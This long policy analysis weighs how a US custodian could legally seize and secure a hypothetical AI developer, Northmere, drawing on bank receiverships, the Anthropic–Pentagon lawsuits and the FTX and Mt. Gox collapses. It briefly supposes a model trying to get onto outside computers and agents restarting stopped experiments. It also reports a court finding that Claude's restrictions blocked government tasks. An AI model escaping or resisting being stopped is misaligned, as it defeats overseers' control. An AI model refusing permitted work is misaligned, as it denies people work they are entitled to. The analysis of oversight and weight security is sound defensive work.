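*Sharpe v. FDIC* (1997) reached the opposite result. The Sharpes had agreed to give up their claim on a property in return for a payment from Pioneer Bank. They handed over the documents, but the bank failed before they could collect. The FDIC then refused to pay and kept the documents. The appeals court decided that the statute didn't let the FDIC take the benefit of a contract without paying for it, so the clause didn't protect the agency. Some other appeals courts would have called this a misuse of a power the FDIC had.

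A custodian for AI firms would need its own statutory clause explicitly barring courts from issuing injunctions against it. In *Sierra Club Lone Star Chapter v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1993), the judges refused to give up their power to issue injunctions unless Congress had clearly and unambiguously removed it. A president who seized Northmere under emergency powers couldn't create this protection by executive order.

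### What the owners can still do

The owners can contest the appointment itself, but they must file quickly. Under the U.S. Code, a company in FHFA's custody has 30 days to ask a federal judge to remove the agency. A credit union has only ten days, according to a Justice Department brief in *Lafayette Fed. Credit Union v. National Credit Union Admin*. These deadlines apply only to filing, so custody can continue for months while the judge decides.

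FHFA's version also gives the right to sue to the company, which the agency now controls, so in practice Northmere's former directors would have to bring the case. If they had consented to the takeover, as the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did, the shareholders would have little chance of using that right. The judge must either dismiss the case or remove the agency, and cannot keep it in place under tighter conditions.

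Owners may also get past the bar with a constitutional claim. Under the D.C. Circuit's *Nat'l Trust for Historic Pres. v. Fed. Deposit Ins* (1994), the bar doesn't apply when the FDIC goes beyond its "statutorily prescribed, constitutionally permitted" powers. A custodian who took over Northmere to punish its founders for criticising the President would arguably have exceeded those powers. But winning a constitutional claim doesn't always undo the custodian's decisions. In *Collins*, the justices agreed with shareholders that Congress had unconstitutionally restricted the President's power to fire FHFA's director, but they left the deal with the Treasury in place.

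The clauses also don't stop owners from claiming damages for a broken contract. Shareholders in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, including the investment firm Fairholme, argued that the same deal broke an implied promise in their share contracts to treat them fairly. The first jury couldn't agree in 2022. In August 2023, eleven years after the deal, a second jury awarded the shareholders $612.4 million, but the verdict left the deal in place. Interest later raised the judgment to about $812 million. In March 2025 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the defendants appealed.

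### Would the government have to pay for the firm?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Owners of seized banks have claimed this money and lost. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992) and *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), the federal appeals court that hears these claims reasoned roughly as follows:

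1. Owners get their property subject to the limits that the law already places on it.
2. Banking has long been heavily regulated, and anyone who buys a bank knows that regulators can seize it if it becomes unsound.
3. Bank owners therefore never had the right to keep the regulators out, so a lawful seizure doesn't take that right away.

The second step fails for Northmere. When its founders built the company, no law allowed anyone to seize an AI developer, and its investors had no reason to expect a seizure. Congress could pass such a law now, but developers founded before it would still have a good argument. Newer developers might have one too, because the Supreme Court decided in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that buying property after a restriction is enacted doesn't automatically defeat a claim. The bank cases also rest on generations of accepted practice, which a new law would lack.

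Two wartime cases are closer to Northmere's position than the bank cases. In 1943 the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court held that the government owed one owner only a little over $2,000 for losses during government operation. *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) is more worrying for the Treasury. The Army took over an Omaha laundry for several years, and the owners lost their customers. The Court held that compensation had to cover the temporary loss of the business as a going concern, as well as rent for the building and machines.

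Suppose investors valued Northmere at $60 billion before the takeover, and a judge decides that a frozen Northmere is worth $5 billion. The government could owe the $55 billion difference. The government would reply that the $60 billion valuation depended on releasing a next model that was too dangerous to release, and a judge might well accept part of that argument.

The government might avoid paying if it only ordered Northmere to stop. During the Second World War, it closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for other mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation, in part because officials had never taken possession of the mines. Northmere's situation would be closer to that of the gold mines if a halt order left its managers in place, and to that of the coal mine if a custodian took possession.

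The government's best defence against a compensation claim is that Northmere's unfinished model is dangerous. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that owners can't claim compensation for losing a use of their property that existing law already prohibited. Its example was a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The model might be comparable, but the government would have to show that completing it was already unlawful, for instance as a public nuisance, which would be hard without evidence of a specific danger.

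A compensation claim wouldn't lift the freeze, since the owners would bring it afterwards in a separate court. But the prospect of paying compensation might stop Congress from allowing custody at all, or push it towards halt orders even when the managers can't be trusted to obey them.

### A judge with a 24-hour deadline

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law for failing financial companies, takes a middle course between letting judges suspend a takeover and excluding them. The Treasury Secretary files a sealed petition, and the judge holds a confidential hearing at which the company can object. The judge decides only whether the two findings under review are "arbitrary and capricious", which broadly means that they lack a reasonable basis. If either finding fails, the Secretary can immediately correct and refile the petition. Once the judge approves the takeover, or 24 hours pass without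 a ruling, no court can suspend it during an appeal. The company has 30 days to appeal, and the appeals court applies the same lenient test.

A day may be enough to check whether a business is a financial company close to default, because the evidence is mostly in its accounts. It wouldn't be enough to assess whether Northmere's unfinished model could help someone make a biological weapon. A one-day review would suit simpler questions, such as whether Northmere had kept training after a halt order.

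### Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon

The dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude shows what can happen when judges are free to intervene. In late February and early March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

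Nobody took control of Anthropic, but it expected the measures to cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they stayed in force, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. On March 9 it challenged the measures in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Northern California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit |
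| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, the contractor ban and a designation under a military procurement law | A designation under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Request to suspend the measures | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
| Main ruling | August 27, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| On free speech | Officials retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
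| On fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin thought the government's record was thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures. The day after the designation was finalised, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin took this as evidence that the security concern was a pretext.

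Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern that Claude might not work when needed. Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad.

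The 2018 law limited judicial review by sending all challenges to the D.C. Circuit. That court could have suspended the designation but decided not to. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war.

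FHFA's anti-injunction clause also came up in the California case. FHFA was one of the agencies that had stopped using Claude, and the government argued that Lin couldn't restrain it as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Anthropic didn't respond to the argument, so Lin's injunction covered FHFA but excluded anything it does as conservator.

Neither dispute is over. The government planned to appeal Lin's ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November Morse thought the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour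 of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### What a bar for AI firms should cover

Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. If a judge suspended a freeze at Northmere, the old managers could restart the training run, and if they feared losing the case, they would have a reason to copy or publish the weights. A later ruling for the government couldn't bring those copies back. A wrongful freeze would also do lasting harm, since staff and customers might not return, but the government could pay for much of that harm.

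That is a strong argument for a bar, but officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse their powers. In the DEBT Box case, the SEC's false statements came to light because the defendants could ask the judge to lift the freeze. If Lin was right about the Pentagon's motives, a strict bar would have exposed Anthropic to the full effect of an illegal punishment for months, unless a judge had acted on its constitutional claims at once.

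Congress could reduce both risks by barring only some court orders. FHFA's clause protects almost anything a conservator does within its powers, but a clause for AI firms could bar judges only from restarting development or returning the weights to the old managers before the case ended. A judge could still step in at any time to stop the custodian from selling, sharing, deleting or using the weights, so a government that seized Northmere to get its models would gain very little.

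This wouldn't help a company that officials had frozen in retaliation. To protect such a company, the law could combine Title II's quick first check with a full hearing soon afterwards. A judge would have a few days to decide whether the government had a reasonable basis for the takeover, and if the judge didn't rule in time, it would go ahead. Both sides would then present their evidence, including any claim of retaliation, and custody would end after 60 days unless the judge had confirmed it. Because a slow judge could accidentally let a dangerous model out of custody, the appeals court should be able to extend the deadline once, by perhaps two weeks.

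The law could also require the government to cover the company's losses if the judge found the takeover unjustified. Sixty days of idle research computing at Northmere would cost about $1.4 billion. A liability that large might make officials check their evidence more carefully, although taxpayers would pay it.

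## Taking control in a weekend

Even with the courts on its side, Northmere's custodian would have to take over the offices, computers and accounts before anyone could empty them. The FDIC has more practice at this than any other US agency. It usually closes a bank on a Friday, and customers can normally use it again by Monday under a new owner. But the FDIC tends to prepare in secret for weeks or months beforehand. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with almost no warning, so the FDIC had little time to prepare.

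### How the FDIC closes a bank

The process starts when the agency that chartered the bank warns the FDIC that the bank is likely to fail. An older chapter from an FDIC handbook, *The Resolutions Process*, describes the next steps. The FDIC calls the bank's chief executive, then sends a team of 5 to 15 specialists to collect the loan and deposit records and plan the closure. They don't have time to value every loan, so they examine a sample of each type. If the sampled shop mortgages look likely to lose 20 percent of their value, the team assumes the other shop mortgages will too.

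Meanwhile, the FDIC looks for a buyer. It invites healthy banks that their own regulators have approved, and they sign confidentiality agreements before seeing any records. They study the failing bank in a virtual data room (a secure website) and can sometimes visit if its board agrees. Ideally they submit sealed bids one to two weeks before the closing date. The failing bank can keep trying to save itself, and if it raises enough money, the FDIC calls off the sale.

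The bank has as much reason as the FDIC to keep the sale quiet, because customers who heard about it might withdraw their money and make the bank fail sooner.

The legal steps on closing day follow a fixed order, according to the FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*. The chartering agency revokes the bank's charter, closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver, and the FDIC then transfers whatever the buyer has agreed to take. FDIC staff take custody of the premises and records, put up notices, and work with the bank's employees over the weekend to balance the accounts. The buyer usually reopens the branches by the next business day, although settling the details can take most of a year.

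All this generally takes 90 days or less when a bank is short of capital, according to the FDIC's current handbook. If customers are already withdrawing their money, the FDIC may have only days.

### A least-cost calculation

To apply its least-cost rule, the FDIC compares the bids with each other and with the cost of paying the insured depositors and liquidating the bank. The older handbook chapter gives a simplified formula for the cost of liquidation:

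FDIC's cost = (loss on assets − owners' equity − other creditors' loss) × (insured deposits ÷ total deposits)

Take an invented bank with $1 billion of assets:

| Who has a claim on the bank | $ million |
|---|---|
| Insured depositors | 630 |
| Uninsured depositors | 270 |
| Other unsecured creditors | 60 |
| Owners | 40 |

Suppose liquidation would lose $250 million, including the FDIC's expenses. The owners lose their $40 million first, then the other creditors lose their $60 million, which leaves a $150 million loss for the depositors. The FDIC covers the insured depositors' losses, and they hold 70 percent of the deposits, so it loses $105 million. The uninsured depositors lose the other $45 million.

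Suppose a healthy bank offers to take over all the deposits. No depositor would lose anything, so the FDIC would have to cover the full $150 million, minus whatever the buyer pays for the customers. If the buyer pays $60 million, the FDIC's cost is $90 million, which is less than liquidation would cost. If it pays $30 million, the cost is $120 million and the FDIC has to refuse, even if the town then loses its only bank.

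Under a holding mandate, Northmere's custodian could skip this step, because it would have no bidders to recruit or bids to compare. That would spare it much of the work the FDIC does in its 90 days. But it would also have no buyer, and in a bank failure the buyer takes over most of the FDIC's problems on Monday morning.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. Fortune (2023) reported that 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The table combines a timeline from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023) with testimony reported in Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023).

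| March 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | The bank announces that it has sold $21 billion of securities at a $1.8 billion loss and wants to raise $2.25 billion |
| Thursday 9, morning | The bank tells supervisors that deposits are stable |
| Thursday 9, afternoon | Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, first hears that the bank is under stress |
| Thursday 9, by the end of the day | Customers have withdrawn $42 billion |
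| Friday 10, during working hours | California's regulator closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver |
| Saturday 11 | The FDIC reportedly holds an auction |
| Sunday 12 | There is still no buyer, a second bank (Signature) closes, and regulators promise to protect all deposits at both |

Regulators had so little time that they took control before the bank closed on Friday afternoon. To protect the uninsured depositors, they also had to use an exception to the least-cost test that covers threats to the whole financial system.

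The FDIC had no buyer, so it moved the business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controls until it can arrange a sale. The FDIC normally removes the old directors and any executives who contributed to the failure. It called on Tim Mayopoulos, a former chief executive of Fannie Mae, to run this bridge bank, and its chairman introduced him at the FDIC's *Systemic Resolution Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). Another retired banker had prepared to run a bridge bank for First Republic, which failed several weeks later. The FDIC had more time to prepare for that failure, and it sold the bank without needing a bridge.

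Depositors kept leaving Silicon Valley Bank after the takeover. Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, called this the "melting ice cube" problem in his speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*. Mooney (2023) reported that the FDIC received 27 offers from 18 bidders for all or part of the business before it agreed in late March to sell the bridge bank to First Citizens. That August, Axios' *How do we fend off another banking crisis?* (2023) put the FDIC's loss at about $20 billion.

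Hill's speech also lists what the FDIC had lacked. Its software for comparing bids often took staff days to use, which is too slow for a weekend auction. Bidders wanted more time and better-organised data rooms, and Hill thought the rules on who could bid were too strict for large failures. The FDIC was also short of cash. The three large banks that failed that spring left it with $273 billion in Federal Reserve loans, and the penalty interest alone cost about $1 billion.

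### Living wills for banks

Large banks must file resolution plans, often called living wills, to help regulators prepare. A bank's parent company files one plan, which assumes an ordinary bankruptcy. The bank files another with the FDIC, and that plan assumes a receivership.

Until April 2025, the FDIC expected the second kind of plan to describe a hypothetical failure in detail and generally to assume a bridge bank. It then waived both requirements. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Provides Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) explains that the FDIC wanted to focus on information that would help it sell a bank in a weekend, or run one briefly while it looked for a buyer.

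A rule that the FDIC proposed in June 2026 would go further. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), the rule would remove more than half of the required content and exempt banks with less than $100 billion in assets. It would also add some practical items, including a map of the bank's computer systems and the times each day when the bank finishes processing deposits and loan payments. The FDIC needs those times to know when and how it can stop money from moving.

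Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) describes a companion proposal to reward preparation. A large bank's insurance fee rate would fall by half a basis point (0.005 percentage points) if the bank could fill a data room within 48 hours, and by the same amount if it gave the FDIC temporary access to its data in advance. Each discount would save a bank that pays fees on $100 billion about $5 million a year.

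The FDIC also wants to do more of the work itself. In November 2026 it proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest banks to be able to identify insured depositors within 24 hours of failing. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) called the proposal a bet that the FDIC's own systems are now good enough.

These changes make sense if the FDIC can usually find a buyer by Sunday night. They seem riskier if it can't, because banks would no longer have to plan how to keep a failed bank running. An AI custodian under a holding mandate would never have a buyer, so it would need both the operating details the FDIC is adding and some of the planning it is dropping.

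### The first 72 hours at Northmere

Suppose the custodian takes over Northmere at 6 p.m. on a Friday. FHFA also used a weekend to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. But a weekend helps less at an AI firm, because the training run continues and customers keep using the public model. The main advantage is that fewer people are in the office, but the engineers the custodian needs may also be at home.

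The custodian should block every way of copying the model's weights out of the company's systems before stopping the training run or doing anything else that would alert the whole staff. Six more hours would add only about 0.2 percent to a four-month run, while a thief could do much more damage in that time. If the unfinished model's weights take up 2 terabytes, someone with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 27 minutes. But if the danger came from the run itself, for example if the model was trying to get onto outside computers, the custodian would have to stop it at once, even if that meant losing some of the latest training.

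Next, the custodian has to deal with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing code and starting experiments, with little supervision. Northmere might have thousands of them at work on a Friday evening. If a researcher told an agent to keep an experiment going, the agent could restart it minutes after the custodian's engineers stopped it. But other agents may be looking for faults in the public model, and suspending those could take the service down. The quickest safe approach is probably to stop all agents from starting new jobs or sending data out, then work out which ones the public service needs.

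The timetable might look like this, with rough guesses for the number of people:

| Hours | What to reach | What to do there | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Main administrator accounts, the three data centres, outside cloud companies | Take over the accounts, block large transfers, and tell the sites' owners to obey only the custodian | 28 |
| 1–3 | AI agents and scheduled jobs | Block new jobs, suspend research agents, keep those the public model needs | 6 |
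| 3–6 | The training run | Save its current state, stop it, and check at each site that the chips are idle | 18 |
| 6–24 | The public model | Check that it still works and that enough engineers will cover the weekend | 6 |
| 24–48 | Accounts and machines that nobody listed | Search old bills for other cloud companies and contractors | 20 |
| 48–72 | Staff, suppliers and customers | Reopen the offices on Monday, confirm pay, make retention offers, report to the judge | 40 |

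Some of these people would do several of the jobs, but others would have to work in shifts. Thirty posts would need to be covered around the clock: four at each data centre, six on the accounts, six on agents and running jobs, and six on the public model. That takes 90 people. Another 40 at headquarters and 10 at the cloud companies and the data centres' owners bring the total to 140.

The custodian would also need money from the first day, to cover Northmere's $0.5 billion monthly loss until it got out of the research leases.

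### What the FDIC has that an AI custodian wouldn't

The FDIC starts with some knowledge of the bank because examiners visit regularly and the agency watches troubled banks long before it receives a formal warning. That wasn't enough at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors heard on Thursday morning that deposits were stable. An AI agency without resident examiners would know far less, and might not even know which engineers can stop Northmere's training run.

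The FDIC also has a permanent, experienced workforce. It managed more than 1,600 bank failures in the 1980s and early 1990s. But it cut its staff when failures became rare, knowing that it might be short of people if many banks failed at once. It now trains employees from other divisions to help in a crisis.

An AI agency would find it harder to justify a permanent team. There are only a few leading AI developers, and the agency might never take one over, so it would struggle to keep 140 skilled engineers, lawyers and managers waiting. A reserve seems more realistic. Engineers at national laboratories could train for a few weeks a year, and an experienced technology executive could agree to be on call, as the retired banker was for First Republic. The most suitable engineers work for Northmere's competitors, but borrowing them would let those companies see Northmere's secrets.

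The most serious difference is that a frozen AI firm would have no buyer. When the FDIC sells a bank over a weekend, the buyer supplies managers, computer systems and a reason for customers to stay. The AI firm's custodian would have to supply all of these for years. It would in effect be running a bridge bank with no sale at the end, and the FDIC tries to avoid bridge banks even when it expects them to last only weeks.

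### What an AI resolution plan would contain

Much of the missing knowledge could come from a resolution plan that Northmere had to file while it was healthy. A useful one would cover at least:

- every data centre and cloud account the firm uses, and who can switch off each one
- the location of every copy of the weights
- every large training job, how to stop it safely and how long that takes
- what its AI agents can do, who is responsible for them, and which ones the public model depends on
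- the smallest team that could keep the public model running, with phone numbers
- customers, such as hospitals, that an outage could put in danger
- contract terms that require data-centre owners and cloud companies to obey a custodian immediately
- enough cash, or a promised loan, to cover the first few months

The information would go out of date quickly. Regulators took almost a year to respond to the plans that 15 banking organisations submitted in October 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026). Northmere could start and finish a training run in that time. Hill has argued that being able to produce an accurate list of key employees when a bank fails is worth more than having a list in an old plan. The same applies to lists of running jobs and agents, which may change every hour.

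So the agency should test whether Northmere can produce a current list quickly, perhaps within two hours. Under the FDIC's proposal, banks would get at least four weeks' notice of a data-room test. That is reasonable for testing whether a bank can assemble its files, but an AI developer could use four weeks to tidy records that would be disorganized on an ordinary Friday, so at least some tests should come without notice.

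The agency should plan the takeover using information the company is required to supply, because Northmere's managers would be unlikely to put their best effort into planning their own removal. Cleary Gottlieb points out that European authorities already write resolution plans for their banks, using information the banks provide.

A complete plan would also be very useful to a thief. Sullivan & Cromwell noted that the FDIC's fee proposal doesn't discuss the cybersecurity risks of data rooms and access to banks' data. An AI agency would have to be much more careful. It should store the plan offline, show most of the team only the part they need, and never include the weights or working passwords.

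### How secrecy fails

A failing bank's managers usually cooperate with the FDIC's secret preparations, since a leak could start a run. Northmere's managers would have an incentive to resist, and if the agency told them it was planning a takeover, they could use the time to copy the weights, move work abroad or go to court. The agency therefore couldn't send a team to study the firm for three months, as the FDIC does, unless such visits were already routine.

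The size of the operation makes a leak likely too. Suppose 200 people know about it, including the custodian's team, officials, lawyers and staff at the cloud companies, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it. If those chances are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person does. With 20 people, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The agency could keep the plan from most of the team until Friday by calling them in for what looks like a regular drill.

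The cloud companies are a particular problem because they may also be Northmere's shareholders. The agency needs their help in the first hour, but telling them on Wednesday would give an investor two days to warn Northmere. It would be safer to set up an emergency contact at each cloud company in advance and reveal the target only when the takeover begins.

The agency should still plan for a leak. If a reporter calls on Thursday to ask about a takeover, waiting until Friday evening would give someone at Northmere time to copy the weights many times over. The 28 people in the first row of the timetable should be ready to go immediately, provided the legal order is already signed. The rest of the team could follow over the next day, and the training run could continue for a few hours while they travelled.

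## Securing model weights, code and keys

The closest precedents for securing Northmere's files are the bankruptcies of two cryptocurrency exchanges, although a model is harder to secure than a coin. When FTX failed in 2022, thieves took several hundred million dollars within a day. Mt. Gox, which failed in 2014, found 200,000 bitcoins in a wallet that its managers had thought was empty.

A bitcoin is an entry in a public ledger, the blockchain. Anyone who knows the right private key, a long secret number, can transfer the coin. People keep their keys in wallets, which can be programs or small devices. A cold wallet stays disconnected from the internet, so a hacker can't reach it remotely.

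### FTX's first night

At about 4:30 a.m. on November 11, 2022, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, agreed to resign. John Ray, who had worked on the collapse of Enron, replaced him as chief executive and put the company into chapter 11 that day. Although there was no trustee, Ray had all the powers of the old management and, as a trustee would, urgently had to find and secure the assets.

Ray (2022), in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, reported that Bankman-Fried and a co-founder, Gary Wang, had controlled access to most of FTX's cryptocurrency, and that the master login for the private keys was an unsecured group email account. Ray's team later discovered that FTX had stored the keys to more than $100 million of coins unencrypted on a server, according to The Block. Many employees could open a password vault with keys to billions of dollars more, and any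 one of them could have moved the money alone. Other keys had no backup, so losing one would have meant losing the coins.

The theft of more than $400 million from FTX began within hours of its bankruptcy filing. Fortune (2024) reported that a gang member used a fake ID in an FTX employee's name to take over the employee's phone account at a phone shop in Texas. The gang could then intercept the security codes FTX's systems sent to that phone. Prosecutors didn't name the victim company, but security researchers identified it as FTX from the date and amount of the theft.

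FTX's staff tried to move the remaining coins before the thieves could reach them. The cold wallets they had requested from BitGo, a company that stores cryptocurrency, weren't ready. Blockworks' *New report shows ‘chaos’ during FTX hack last November* describes how Wang instead sent $400 million to $500 million in coins to a pocket-sized device that belonged to one of Ray's advisers. This was sensible that night, but it relied on Wang, a co-founder who soon faced fraud charges, and it left the coins on one person's device.

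About $662 million had left FTX's wallets, and for a day or so outsiders couldn't tell how much had been stolen and how much had been moved to safety. The analytics firm Elliptic estimated that $477 million was missing and that FTX might have moved another $186 million to storage itself, Fortune (2022) reported. Six days after the filing, Ray said that unauthorised transfers came to at least $372 million and that his team had secured about $740 million. By April 2023 the team had secured more than $1.4 billion and identified another $1.7 billion to recover, according to CoinGeek. FTX (2026) scheduled its fifth payment to creditors, about $900 million, for July 31, 2026.

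Ray also had to compete with Bahamian authorities for control of FTX's assets. The day before the bankruptcy filing, the Bahamian securities regulator froze the assets of FTX's local subsidiary, and a provisional liquidator took charge of it. The liquidator asked a New York court for recognition, while Ray was running the main case from Delaware. crypto.news' *FTX adviser rescued $500m during November 2022 hack* says the founders used Wang's access to send about $400 million to the Bahamian regulator. Bankman-Fried told a reporter he wanted to "win a jurisdictional battle vs. Delaware". The two sides agreed to cooperate in January 2023.

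They fought over the coins because only one side could hold a given coin. If one of Northmere's data centres were abroad, the foreign government and the US custodian could each end up with a complete copy of the model. A settlement would have to include a promise to delete one copy, and neither side could fully verify the deletion.

### The forgotten wallet at Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox, based in Tokyo, had been the world's biggest bitcoin exchange. It stopped withdrawals on February 7, 2014, and filed for bankruptcy protection three weeks later. About 850,000 bitcoins were missing, including 750,000 that belonged to customers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mt. Gox finds $116m worth of bitcoins*.

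On March 7, a week after the filing, Mt. Gox checked a wallet in a format it had stopped using in 2011 and found about 200,000 bitcoins. The company took another week to move them offline and announced the discovery several days after that. BusinessTech's *Mt.Gox finds 200,000 “forgotten” bitcoins* reported that people watching the blockchain had noticed the coins moving before the announcement.

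A Tokyo court put the company into liquidation that spring, and a trustee, Nobuaki Kobayashi, took over. By March 2018 he had raised enough from selling some of the coins to cover creditors' claims at their original value. But the price of bitcoin had risen enormously, and a plan approved in 2021 gave creditors most of their repayment in coins. Nygaard (2026) reports in *Mt. Gox Repayment Timeline* that Kobayashi still had about 142,000 bitcoins for this plan in September 2023, more than nine years after the collapse.

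Repayments in coins began in July 2024 and reached about 19,500 of an estimated 24,000 creditors by March 2025. Most of the others hadn't finished the paperwork or had run into problems with the transfer. Kobayashi has extended the deadline four times, most recently to October 31, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Mt. Gox Pushes Creditor Repayment Deadline to Oct. 31, 2027* (2026). The estate's wallets held about 34,400 bitcoins in October 2026, only about 300 fewer than a year earlier.

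So a custodian can hold digital assets for a decade. Kobayashi could also show that he still had them, since anyone can look up a wallet's balance on the blockchain.

### Five jobs for the custodian

Both exchanges kept poor track of what they owned. Mt. Gox overlooked nearly a quarter of its missing coins, and Ray complained that FTX's founders hadn't identified all the wallets. Northmere's custodian should therefore start an inventory on the first night, but secure the copies it knows about without waiting for a complete list. It can search for duplicates by their hashes, which are short digital fingerprints calculated from files and are the same for identical files. Changing a single number in a model changes its hash, though, so the custodian would also have to look for unusually large files and check old transfer records.

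The inventory should record who owns each asset. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues note in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that a bankrupt company may own only its improvements to a licensed model. The reverse could happen at Northmere. If a hospital had adapted Northmere's model using its own patient records, the hospital might own the adaptations, in which case the custodian couldn't simply take or delete them.

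The custodian has to replace passwords and also the phone numbers and email addresses that people use to recover their logins, because the FTX thieves got in through a phone account. It also has to end all open sessions and give physical security keys to the few people who still need access. Northmere's programs also log in to each other, and its AI agents may have their own credentials. Cancelling all of these at once could take the public model down, so the custodian should start with the ones that can read the weights.

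The custodian then has to move the most sensitive files to storage it controls. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. The custodian could put the unfinished model on encrypted drives in a vault, with no network connection. It should buy the drives beforehand so it doesn't have to borrow someone's personal device, as FTX did. Moving files can also create risks. Ray's advisers warned that even trying to open some of FTX's data stores might expose the contents to thieves.

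The public model's weights can't be locked in a vault while customers are using it. The custodian could run the model on chips that keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. That makes theft harder, but it offers little protection against a thief who can tamper with the hardware or find a flaw in it.

The custodian should also split the keys that decrypt the stored weights, so that no one person can open them. In a standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, a computer hides the key in an equation and gives each person one point on its curve. Suppose the key is 7 and the equation is

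y = 7 + 2x + 3x²

Five people could each get one of the points for x = 1 to 5, where y is 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three points are enough to work out the equation and recover the 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key.

Requiring three of the five shares balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of losing their share in a given year, and the losses are independent. The chance of losing the key that year is then less than 0.01 percent, compared with nearly 10 percent if all five shares were necessary. At Northmere, the custodian could hold one share, and a court, a technical agency, a national laboratory and Congress's auditor could hold the others. But splitting the key protects the model only while it stays encrypted. Once three people decrypt it, anyone who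 controls the computer it is on could copy it.

Finally, the custodian needs a record of who has opened, moved or copied each file. It should send that record immediately to another agency so that a dishonest administrator can't edit it. At FTX, Bankman-Fried often used messages that deleted themselves, and the confusion over the $662 million shows why even emergency transfers need a log. Logs mostly help catch a thief after the theft, so the custodian should also limit how much data can leave its systems. If a thief could send out only 5 gigabytes a day unnoticed, copying a 2-terabyte model would take 400 days.

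### Why a model is harder to secure than a coin

Bitcoin thefts show up on a public ledger, which is why Elliptic could estimate FTX's losses within a day. If someone copied Northmere's weights, the original files would still be in place, and only Northmere's own logs might show the theft. A careful thief could try to erase those logs.

Once FTX's team had transferred a coin to a new wallet, the old keys could also no longer control it, no matter how many employees had seen them. Northmere's custodian could move the model to a vault and change every password, but a former manager with a copy on a drive at home would still have the model. A court can undo the theft of a coin by getting it back, but a thief who returns a model may have kept another copy.

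A model is harder to use than a coin, however, because running a large one takes many expensive chips and improving it takes many more. Governments could ask cloud companies to look for customers who are running Northmere's model, and investigators could sometimes recognise it from its answers. These measures might stop a disgruntled employee who had to rent the chips, but not a foreign government or a competitor with its own data centres.

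### Where the copies would be

Even an honest developer has many copies of its models, mostly for ordinary reasons.

| Location | Why a copy is there | What the custodian could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips serving the public | Each group of chips needs its own copy to answer users | Keep only as many as the service needs |
| Saves from the training run | Engineers need a recent version if something breaks | Seal the latest and account for the rest |
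| Backups | Storage systems make them automatically, often in another city | Stop the automatic copying, then search |
| Cloud companies | They offer the model to their own customers | Order them to list and lock every copy |
| Partners and outside testers | They adapt the model or check its safety | Inspect where the contract or a court allows |
| Staff machines | Researchers experiment with smaller versions | Collect and search the machines |

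If Northmere saved the model every six hours during a four-month training run and kept every save, it would have about 480 copies from training alone. The last few dozen would be nearly as capable as the finished model. Automatic backup systems can also restore files that the custodian has just deleted.

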